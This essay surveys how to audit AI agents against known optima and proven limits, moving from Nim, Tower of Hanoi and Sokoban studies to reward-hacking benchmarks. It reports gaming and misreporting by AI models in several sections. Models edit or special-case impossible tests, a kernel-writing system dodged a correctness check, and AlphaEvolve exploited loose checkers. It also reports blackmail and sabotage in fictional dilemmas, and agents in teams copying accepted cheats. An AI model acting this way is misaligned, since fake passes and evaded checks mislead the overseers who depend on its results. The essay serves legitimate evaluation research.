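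Counting mistakes this way can miss a failure to win. A program could move its king back and forth, preserving a theoretical win on every move, and never deliver checkmate. Under chess's fifty-move rule, its opponent could then claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. According to a tablebase that ignores the rule, the program would have made no mistakes. Haque and colleagues do not determine how often this would happen to Leela. To count such failures, an auditor needs to use a tablebase that includes the rule or play the games to the end.

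### Nim and the difference between winning and knowing the rule

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from piles. A player may take any number of counters, but only from one pile per turn, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim has an exact rule that works for any number of piles. Write the pile sizes in binary and count the ones in each column. For piles of 3, 4 and 5:

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
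|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win by making every count even. Here only the twos column has an odd count, and the only winning move is to reduce the pile of 3 to 1, which makes that count even without changing the others.

The rule works because any move from an all-even position makes at least one column odd, and the other player can always make every column even again. The empty board is all even, so the player who keeps doing this takes the last counter.

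In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style agent on Nim by self-play. The smallest board had piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the larger ones added a pile of 11 and then one of 13. They tested whether the agent's value network could tell won positions from lost ones. The last column of the table, derived from the rule, shows how well a program would do if it always answered that the player to move wins.

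| Piles | Possible positions | Value network correct | Always answering "win" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis treat 50 percent as random guessing and 90 percent as a good result. Given the last column, 90 percent is much less impressive, and on the larger boards the network did far worse than a constant answer. This is probably because lost positions are rare among all possible positions, but training games contain about as many positions labelled lost as won, since the players alternate and one of them loses.

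The agent's choice of moves is better evidence. On five piles, its policy found winning moves much more often than chance, but on seven it was hardly better than random. Its rating against earlier versions of itself still rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off, so an auditor who watched only the rating would have seen steady progress for most of that time.

The five-pile agent shows how narrow such progress can be. On the starting position, its policy gave a probability of 97.9 percent to the winning move, which is to take the whole pile of 9. When the pile of 7 is reduced to 5, the winning move is to take 7 counters from the pile of 9, but the policy gave 97.4 percent to taking 8, which loses. A search of more than 4 million simulations tried the winning move only about nine times and never chose it. The search used over a thousand times as many simulations as the game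 has positions, while a backward computation would have solved the game by handling each position a few times.

Zhou and Riis argue that the rule for winning Nim is hard to learn because of parity, or whether a count is odd or even. In chess or Go, a player who sees part of the board can usually guess who is ahead, but in Nim, hiding even a small part of the position can make the rest useless for predicting the winner. Learning is also harder because the agent learns from the results of its own early games, which are full of errors.

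Two control experiments support the explanation. In the first, the researchers replaced the neural networks with lookup tables and trained on the five-pile board as before. The tables found the best move about twice as often as the policy network. In the second, the researchers changed the game so that each player owned certain piles and could take counters only from those. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the neural agent learned it within ten rounds of training.

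These results come from a small network of one type, and Zhou and Riis say the results don't prove that self-play learning can't master Nim. They suggest trying networks that ignore the order of the piles, which doesn't affect the rule.

A *champion* is an agent that gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an *expert* is one that finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. A champion may need to learn very little. On a board with one pile of two counters and 100 single counters, the first player wins by taking the whole pile of two. Every move after that removes one counter, so neither player can make a mistake. An agent that had memorised this opening would win every game from the start, but might still be unable to tell who wins from other positions on the same board.

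Strength in the positions that come up in play is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned the rule. Zhou and Riis also report that Leela once failed to find a forced checkmate in five moves after examining more than a million positions, although a conventional chess program would usually find it almost instantly. Researchers have exploited such blind spots to beat strong Go programs, as a later section explains. An auditor testing for the rule should draw positions from the whole game, including those a strong player would avoid, and report the results for common and rare positions separately.

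### A puzzle test that needed auditing

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, used puzzles to test reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of thought before answering. One puzzle was Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first move all the others out of the way, and afterwards move them all back on top. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

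M(n) = 2 M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023.

The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew, at around eight disks in Tower of Hanoi. As the models approached that point, they also began to write less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the instructions didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general reasoning abilities beyond a certain complexity.

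The study used the known optimum to set the difficulty, but any legal sequence of moves that reached the goal passed, however long. In Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the instructions still asked for the fewest moves. Lawsen (2025) noted in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that a model that followed those instructions was attempting a much harder task than the one the researchers graded.

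Worse, Lawsen found that the original river-crossing test included puzzles with no solution and scored every model as having failed them. In the puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three people. The researchers could have caught this with a computer search. With six pairs, the 12 people and the boat can each be on either bank, so there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 positions, which a computer can search in well under a second.

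Another objection was that long answers might exceed the models' token limits. Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the one for 13 takes about 82,000, while the limit for most models was 64,000. This limit can't explain failures at eight disks. An earlier version of Lawsen's reply wrongly assumed that models had to repeat the whole list of moves at each step, which put the limit at about seven disks. In the corrected version, Lawsen argues that models stop early to keep their answers short, and quotes output from one model that gives this reason.

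When Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, nearly all the programs were correct, though there were too few trials for firm conclusions. Writing such a program shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can carry out 255 moves without an error, which is what the original test measured.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to remove Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and river crossings with six or more pairs. They replied that with eight disks, models made their first error at around move 40, long before they reached their token limit. Models also mostly failed river crossings with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The faulty puzzles therefore made the models' failure look worse than it was, but they did not cause it.

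*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated parts of the study with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable river-crossing puzzles. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty here. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back repeatedly, so 100 pairs need 197 trips but hardly any planning. In Tower of Hanoi, the model still failed at about eight disks when it had to give only a few moves at a time, which is evidence against answer length as the main cause of failure.

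A small error rate per move can produce a sudden collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and never recovers from an error, it solves n disks with probability

p^(2ⁿ − 1)

If a model has the same 0.999 probability of getting each move right in the Tower of Hanoi, its chance of completing the shortest solution without an error is 97 percent for five disks, 77 percent for eight, 36 percent for ten and under 2 percent for twelve. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled disk labels, and found that the fall in accuracy fitted an accumulation of small errors better than a failure of reasoning.

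*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and again found sharp falls in accuracy, often of more than 50 percent. The paper treats an abrupt fall as a sign of shallow pattern-matching, on the assumption that genuine reasoning would decline gradually. The formula also weakens this assumption, because each extra disk in Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, so even a careful reasoner with a tiny error rate would fail abruptly.

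Systems built around language models can solve much larger puzzles. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system used separate model calls for each small step and chose the answer by vote.

Voting works when errors are occasional and random. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that it fails in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places, because each model gets a few particular steps wrong more than half the time. More votes then only confirm the wrong answer. They had the models look several steps ahead whenever the votes disagreed. With this lookahead and the solution method in its instructions, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 80 percent of runs with 17 pieces on each side, which takes 323 moves. The models in the Apple study had collapsed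 at about four pieces a side, or 24 moves. Developers have since released stronger models than any of these, so the thresholds are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Looking inside the Sokoban player

In all these tests, the auditor sees only moves and has to guess what produced them. The Sokoban network described at the start is one of the few cases where researchers can check the guess. It often begins a level by walking in circles before it pushes any boxes. Each step loses 0.1 points, so an auditor with a table of best moves would record each of these steps as a loss.

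Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the agent circles to gain time for computation. The network updates its plan at every step, making it longer and better over the first few steps. When the researchers showed it the starting position several times before its first move, it solved more levels. Solving a level earns 10 points, so an extra step is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by about one percentage point. Circling would be wasteful for a player with unlimited time to think, but it may well be optimal for this network. As with the agent that had no clock, the reference optimum depends on the information and computation available to the agent.

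The network's memory also predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. An auditor who can read this plan could in principle spot a mistake before the agent makes it. This matters in Sokoban because some moves, such as pushing a box into a corner, can't be undone.

The network prunes a route at a wall by passing negative signals back along it. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues removed these signals, and the agent ignored the wall. When they cut the connections through which competing directions suppress each other, the network could no longer settle on a plan.

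This kind of evidence can help show whether an agent has learned a general rule, a question the Nim agent's rating left open. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the connections that extend routes in the Sokoban network represent how each move changes a position. The network applies these connections everywhere on the board, which is a reason to expect the agent to cope with unfamiliar levels. The 2024 study did extend the agent to much larger puzzles than those it had trained on. Move comparisons alone could have shown only that it succeeded on the levels tested.

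Finding a plan doesn't show that the plan is good, so an auditor still needs a solver to count the wasted moves. The method also takes far more work than comparing moves. Mikulik and colleagues could compare their agents' memories with a known Bayes-optimal state, but the Sokoban researchers had to work out the algorithm from the network, and they describe their account as partial. The network has 1.28 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

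## Scores above a proven limit

A score above a proven limit, such as a five-disk Tower of Hanoi apparently solved in 20 moves, means that at least one assumption behind the limit is false. The agent may have broken the rules, the scoring program may have a fault, the simulator may differ from the problem it represents, or the proof may contain an error or apply to a slightly different problem. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened. It also doesn't prove intent, because an agent that finds a fault by accident gets the same score as one that searched for it. When a German regional train used less energy than its computed optimum, the energy model was wrong and the driver had done nothing improper.

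Many limits apply to averages, so a score above the limit may also be due to luck. In the two-pull bandit game described earlier, no strategy can average more than 1.108, but the best strategy collects 2 in a third of its runs. Over 10,000 runs, luck typically changes the average by less than 0.01, so an average of 1.2 would be strong evidence of a fault.

### Limits and records

A best known result is not a proven limit, so a good agent may beat it legitimately. The train-driving agent that beat a numerical method may be an example.

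AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical objects, often beats the best known result. A language model writes and modifies search programs, a checking program scores what they find, and the next round starts from the best programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. It improved on the best known result in 23 of them and matched it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

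One of these problems has both a record and a proven limit. It concerns functions f that are never negative and are zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Each function has a score:

score(f) = max over t of ∫ f(x) f(t − x) dx / ( ∫ f(x) dx )²

Mathematicians want to know how low the score can go. A flat function scores 2. The function 1/√(2x + 1/2) scores π/2, or about 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured was the best possible. A numerical search later reached 1.50992. AlphaEvolve then beat that, and its cheapest setup did so with a few dollars' worth of language-model use. Mathematicians have also proved that no function can score below 1.28.

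A reported score of 1.27 would therefore prove that something was wrong, but a score of 1.50 could be a discovery. An auditor who had mistaken 1.571 for a limit would have rejected two valid improvements.

### Coding tests with an honest pass rate of zero

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) presents programming tasks on which the honest score is zero. It adapts tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software projects. Each task has a written description and tests that run the finished code and compare its output with the expected values.

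A language model changed the tests so that they contradicted the description. In the *one-off* version, one expected value is wrong. If the description implies that f(2) is 4, the test might require 5. In the *conflicting* version, the tests require both 4 and 5. The models' instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and report any test that contradicted the description, so a model that obeyed would never pass.

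Each version has 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench and 349 from SWE-bench. To check the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the altered tests on the correct solution and on the unrepaired software, and discarded any task whose tests either one passed. This removed 8.8 percent of the one-off tasks and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so its tasks were not checked this way.

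Of the eight models tested, GPT-5 cheated most often, passing 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent of the conflicting tasks, and o3 passed 49 percent. Models cheated much less on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 percent of the one-off tasks. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the test cases specially or interfered with the comparison of results. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

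Models were also more likely to cheat when the original task was easy, the opposite of what Roth and colleagues found in their text games. Zhong and colleagues suggest that in a large software project, even cheating may require understanding the code.

Stricter instructions greatly lowered pass rates on the short problems. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92 percent with loose instructions to 1 percent with the strict ones, and o3's fell from above 85 percent to 33 percent. However, the loosest instructions told models both to follow the description and to pass all the tests. No model could do both, so a pass under that wording is poor evidence of cheating. Stricter wording mattered less on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 percent.

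Letting models end a task by flagging it for a human worked better for some of them. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The OpenAI models, at least, seem to have cheated largely because the standard setup kept prompting them to try again.

Some passes were probably not deliberate cheating. When the researchers hid the tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero, and most of the remaining passes seemed to come from code general enough to accept unexpected tests. In another case, Claude Opus 4.1 prioritized outdated settings that it was supposed to replace, and gave compatibility with older code as the reason. The researchers could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

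Some of the benchmark's tasks are faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of how rewarding misbehaviour in training affects models, excluded 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the altered test files were broken, and some of those files would not run. An agent that repairs such a file breaks the rule against changing tests, but this is hardly the same as cheating. If the 2025 experiments had the same faults, GPT-5's rate on the sound conflicting tasks could be anywhere from 43 percent (if it passed every broken task) to 67 percent (if it passed none).

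Newer models still pass impossible tests. Anthropic ran its own version on two Claude models, and *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates:

| Model | Coding, no warning | Coding, told not to cheat | Computer use, no warning | Computer use, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
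| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

On the computer-use tasks, which involved operating programs through their windows and menus, Opus 4.6 cheated more often after the warning. These tasks differ from ImpossibleBench's, so the figures can't show whether models have improved since 2025.

*hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* argues that artificial tests like these risk measuring the wrong thing, because they show whether models can exploit bad specifications. How often a model cheats on impossible tasks is a poor estimate of how often it cheats in ordinary work, where most tasks have an honest solution. But tests in ordinary work sometimes contradict the task description, and a developer would want to know what the model does when that happens.

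### Speed claims and hardware limits

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write faster *kernels*, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on graphics processors (GPUs). *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents it as the first comprehensive framework for discovering and optimising kernels automatically. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, a standard software library for AI.

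Users soon tested the results. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (2025). In a correction quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases, and had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, tightened the evaluation and promised a revised paper.

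Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the false result to a bug in the code, while Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), that the system had found a way to cheat. The false speed-up is consistent with both descriptions.

A short calculation can expose some claims of this kind before anyone reads the code. A kernel has to carry out a certain number of operations and move a certain number of bytes to and from memory, so its running time can't be less than

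T_min = max( operations / operations per second, bytes / bytes per second )

Suppose a kernel adds two lists of a billion 4-byte numbers. It has to read 8 gigabytes and write 4. NVIDIA's B200 GPU has a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, so moving the data takes at least 12/8,000 of a second, or 1.5 milliseconds. The additions take far less time, so memory bandwidth sets the limit. If the standard program takes 3 milliseconds, no kernel that does the whole computation can be more than twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up would mean moving 40 terabytes per second, five times the GPU's bandwidth.

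Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, calculated such limits for 235 kernel problems taken from 124 AI models. ("SOL" stands for "speed of light", engineers' name for the fastest time the hardware allows.) If T is the kernel's time and T_b the time of a good existing program, the kernel's score is

S = 1 / ( 1 + (T − T_min) / (T_b − T_min) )

The existing program scores 0.5 and a kernel at the hardware limit scores 1. In the example above, with the 3-millisecond program as T_b, a kernel that takes 2 milliseconds scores 0.75. A kernel with a reported time of 0.3 milliseconds would score 5, which is above the scale's maximum of 1. Lin and colleagues treat any time below the limit as an "audit signal" and check the kernel for cheating and the limit for mistakes.

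The limit may be wrong because the tool that calculates it considers only the size and shape of the data, not the values. Suppose the second list in the example is always all zeros. A kernel that copies the first list moves 8 gigabytes instead of 12, and can finish in 1 millisecond, always with the right answer. Whether this is a clever solution or an exploit depends on whether the designers meant the zeros to be part of the problem.

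Whether a large speed-up over ordinary software is suspicious depends on the problem. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes the tool, applies it to KernelBench, a widely used set of GPU problems. The hardware limit would allow an average speed-up over PyTorch of 4.3 times for single operations and 54.6 times for complete models. A claimed speed-up of 50 times would therefore usually be suspicious for a single operation but could be genuine for a complete model. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* added a guideline for checking whether claimed speed-ups are plausible, after finding kernels that did no work.

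Lin and colleagues used agents to produce good existing programs. These agents had a median score of 0.732, so most of their kernels still had room to improve. The researchers also rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent, for reward hacking, which they found by monitoring the programs as they ran and having a language model inspect the code. The most common exploit, in 6.4 percent of submissions, was calculating with less precision than the problem required. Other submissions tampered with the timer or reused stored answers. A kernel can use any of these exploits and still have a recorded time that the hardware allows.

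### Loose checkers and faulty physics

AlphaEvolve also exploited the programs that scored its work. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon" and trace some cases to checkers that tested a condition only at selected points when it should have held everywhere.

In *math discovery at scale*, Terence Tao (2025), one of the mathematicians on the project, describes a search for polygons in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. The checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners in almost the same spot, so the checker could not distinguish their distances. The result scored highly but was useless as an answer.

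The remedy was to credit only what the checker could prove. Exact arithmetic uses whole numbers and fractions, without rounding. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range certain to contain the true value, and the checker scores the worst case in that range.

The team took this approach with the moving-sofa problem, which is to find the shape of largest area that can slide round a right-angled corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's movement as a list of positions. The team's checker counted only the parts of the sofa that it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement, because a sofa that fit at every listed position could still pass through a wall between them. With this checker, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the optimal sofa and found new designs for other versions of the problem, including one in three dimensions.

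Exact checking is especially useful when the proven limit is far from the record. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) concerns a number called ω. The work of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers grows roughly as n to the power ω, and ω can't be less than 2 because the answer has n² entries to fill in. The best proven upper bound is well above 2, so a rounding error could produce a false record without coming near 2. The researchers therefore converted their solution to fractions and recalculated everything exactly, replacing any logarithm with a fraction that couldn't make the result look better than it was.

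Such exploits are much older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases from artificial evolution, in which a program repeatedly copies and alters the best-scoring designs. In one case, simulated creatures evolved to exploit errors in the calculation of their movement. The simulator used Euler's method, which advances time in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The method was accurate enough for ordinary movements but not for very fast ones.

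A weight on a frictionless spring shows the error. Its energy should never change, but under Euler's method each step multiplies the energy by

1 + (ωh)²

where h is the length of a step and ω now stands for how fast the weight oscillates. If ωh is 0.1, the energy grows by 1 percent per step and is 2.7 times its original value after 100 steps, or about one and a half oscillations. If the weight moves five times as fast, the energy grows by 25 percent per step. Fast movements therefore gave the creatures free energy, which an auditor could have detected by comparing their energy with the work their muscles had done. Once the researchers had corrected the simulator, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

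### Cheating that stays below the limit

Comparing scores with a proven limit doesn't catch cheating that produces a possible score. Suppose a kernel adds only the first 80 percent of the two lists and takes 1.6 milliseconds. It appears to be 1.9 times as fast as the standard program, a speedup within the limit of 2, so only a check of its answers would expose the cheating. Similarly, if a loose checker wrongly gave a function a score of 1.2 in the problem with the 1.28 limit, the error would soon be noticed because that score is impossible, but a wrong score of 1.45 would look like a new record.

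Some problems allow a perfect score, so no score on them can be too high. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a quantity that moves steadily in one direction as a geometric procedure advances, which would help show that the procedure ends. In early runs, AlphaEvolve used a number in the input that reflected how many steps had been taken. That number moves steadily regardless of the geometry, so using it can produce a good score without helping to show that the procedure ends.

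Ordinary coding tasks have the same weakness, because an honest agent can pass every test, so a pass gained by cheating would look the same on a scoreboard. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. Leading models could cheat on 323 of them, or 16 percent, given only the task description.

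Auditors can plant exploits and record who uses them, as in the text games described earlier and in *BAITBENCH* (2026), where five of seven models cheated on more than half of the machine-learning tasks. They can also have another language model read the agent's work, but this is less reliable. Zhong and colleagues tested two such monitors on passing attempts from ImpossibleBench, all of which were known to break the rules. The monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42 to 65 percent on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

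Searching an agent's record for suspicious actions can also produce false alarms. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) looked for patterns of cheating by eight coding models on twenty tasks. On one task, every model showed the same suspicious pattern, which the researchers concluded was probably ordinary engineering.

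## Whether the findings carry over to problems with no known optimum

Few people need an AI agent to play Nim or Tower of Hanoi. Auditors set such problems to learn something about how the agent will do work that nobody can score exactly, such as maintaining software or running a whole tram network. That step needs four premises:

1. The failure comes from the agent and its training, and not from the test problem.
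2. The test problem shares the features that would cause failure in the real task.
3. The agent behaves the same way in a test as in use.
4. Somebody can write down the intended objective of the real task.

Anthropic applies two of these conditions to its own audits. It holds that how much a bad result should change anyone's view of the risk depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model behaves in the audit as it would outside one.

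### Whether the agent or the test is at fault

A test can cause failures that aren't the agent's fault, as the river-crossing puzzles with no solution did. One way to rule this out is to keep the test fixed and change the agent. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) does this with an arithmetic game in which the player must combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for example, 3 × 5 + 7 is a solution. The model receives one file for its answer and another that checks the answer, and it can edit both. The written reward depends on whether the check passes. A second score, which the model never sees, records whether the arithmetic is right. Passing the check with wrong arithmetic counts as reward hacking.

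Khalifa and colleagues trained eight language models on the written reward. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at arithmetic. The researchers then took models that hadn't cheated and trained them on about 15,600 worked answers from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. About 1.2 percent of those answers involved cheating. Several of the models now learned to cheat, and two of them ended up cheating more than 96 percent of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B still didn't. The game and the reward were the same throughout, so the differences must come from the models and their training.

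A comparison in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On a test of tool use, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6 percent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. The survey warns that such rates are specific to the task and setup, and the results in *BAITBENCH* support this warning. Average cheating rates ranged from 20.8 to 76.1 percent across its seven agents, but they varied even more across types of task, from 16.3 to 82.5 percent, so the result of an audit that used only one type would depend heavily on which type it was.

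So the premise is usually true in a weak form. Training strongly affects whether an agent cheats, but the rate an auditor measures depends on both the agent and the test.

### What solved problems leave out

People can solve a problem exactly only if it is small enough for a computer to search or regular enough for a proof. Solved problems therefore tend to have few states, complete rules and a clear end. Software maintenance, by contrast, has vague instructions, thousands of files and other people changing them. If one of those features causes a failure, an audit on a solved problem will probably miss it. But few real tasks depend on parity as Nim does, so a method that fails at Nim may do better elsewhere.

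The agent may also change between the test and the real task, because developers keep replacing agents with more capable ones. In an early study of this, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on the nine flawed rewards mentioned earlier. In the five cases that led to hacking, more capable agents did worse on the true reward, and in four of those the decline was sudden.

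The clearest example is a motorway where cars join from a side road. The true reward favoured short journeys, and the flawed one favoured a high average speed. Small networks let the joining car merge, but larger ones stopped it permanently on the side road because merging slows the other cars. Suppose 20 cars travelling at 20 m/s must slow to 18 m/s to let in another car, which then matches their speed. All 21 cars then average 18 m/s, whereas they would average about 19 m/s if the last car never moved.

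A test of the smaller network would have found nothing wrong, and the trend in its scores would not have helped because the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. Checking whether the two rewards generally agree might have given a warning here, because they were negatively correlated, but in other cases the correlation was positive and agents still hacked the reward. The remaining four flawed rewards did no harm as agents improved.

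A known optimum would have helped here. Anyone who could calculate the best policy for average speed would probably have seen the stationary car before any network was large enough to discover it. An optimum shows where further training leads, which testing today's agent can't show. But it can be calculated only for problems that someone can solve.

A test can also stop predicting performance on the real task if developers train the model on the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma where it can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22 percent of runs. Training it on thousands of similar dilemmas, with answers in which the assistant behaved well, reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons, the rate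 fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these answers reduced it to about 1 percent.

Training of this kind did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike the training cases it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, worked as well on the test and better on a broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider direct training on the test risky, since it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

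These dilemmas have no proven optimum, but the same doubt applies to an agent trained on one maze or one endgame until its gap from the optimum disappears. Its later score on that problem mostly reflects that training.

### Agents that see each other's work

Nearly all the agents in earlier sections worked alone or against an opponent. Agents now often work in teams, and in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what difference that makes. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, where one test contradicts the task, so an honest agent can't pass. The instructions banned special treatment of test cases and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete a task.

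When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which marked code as "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. This comparison might be misleading, because agents facing an easily cheated problem are more likely both to see a cheat and to commit one. Vaid therefore planted the same cheat in the records of other agents and changed only the record's description of it. When the cheat was marked as accepted, 96 percent of agents copied it. This fell to 68 percent when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

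Suppose a company tests its agents one at a time, finds the 7 percent and puts them to work in teams where one agent in five sees an accepted cheat. With Vaid's figures for teams, the expected rate is

0.2 × 94 + 0.8 × 4 = 22 percent

which is three times what the test predicted. The agents' weights are the same in both settings.

Agents can cheat even when working alone. When lone agents' instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who didn't see that sentence and had nothing yet in the record. Small differences in wording can evidently matter as much as a change of task.

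Vaid suggests that agents copy because they take acceptance as permission, and also because the record gives them a method that works. The second explanation matters when interpreting a good test result, because an agent that behaves well alone may not have thought of the cheat. But it can't fully explain the copying, since a working cheat with no name attached raised the cheating rate among lone agents only from 4 to 12 in 60.

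The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw cheats that had been accepted in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time. All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, so the size of the effect in other work is unknown.

### How well tests predict use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* provides some direct evidence on how much it matters for a test to resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They counted several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and later compared the counts with what happened after release.

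For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which had caused trouble for earlier models, were correct in 7 of 13, about as often as chance. The difficult prompts also came from real users, and differed mainly in having been selected for difficulty. Auditors choose solved problems even more selectively.

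Predictions from the replayed conversations were also sometimes badly wrong. For a form of reward hacking called calculator hacking, the predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, including the tools available to the model. If one unrealistic detail can hide a problem 21 times as common as predicted, a rate measured on a board game is no basis for predicting a rate in an office.

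### Whether agents recognise a test

The third premise is fairly safe for a tram agent, which receives the same few numbers in an audit as in service and cannot tell from them that it is being audited. It may still drive differently on new track, as the Karlsruhe agents did, but not because of the audit. The premise is less safe for a language model, which reads instructions, file names and other people's messages, any of which may suggest a test.

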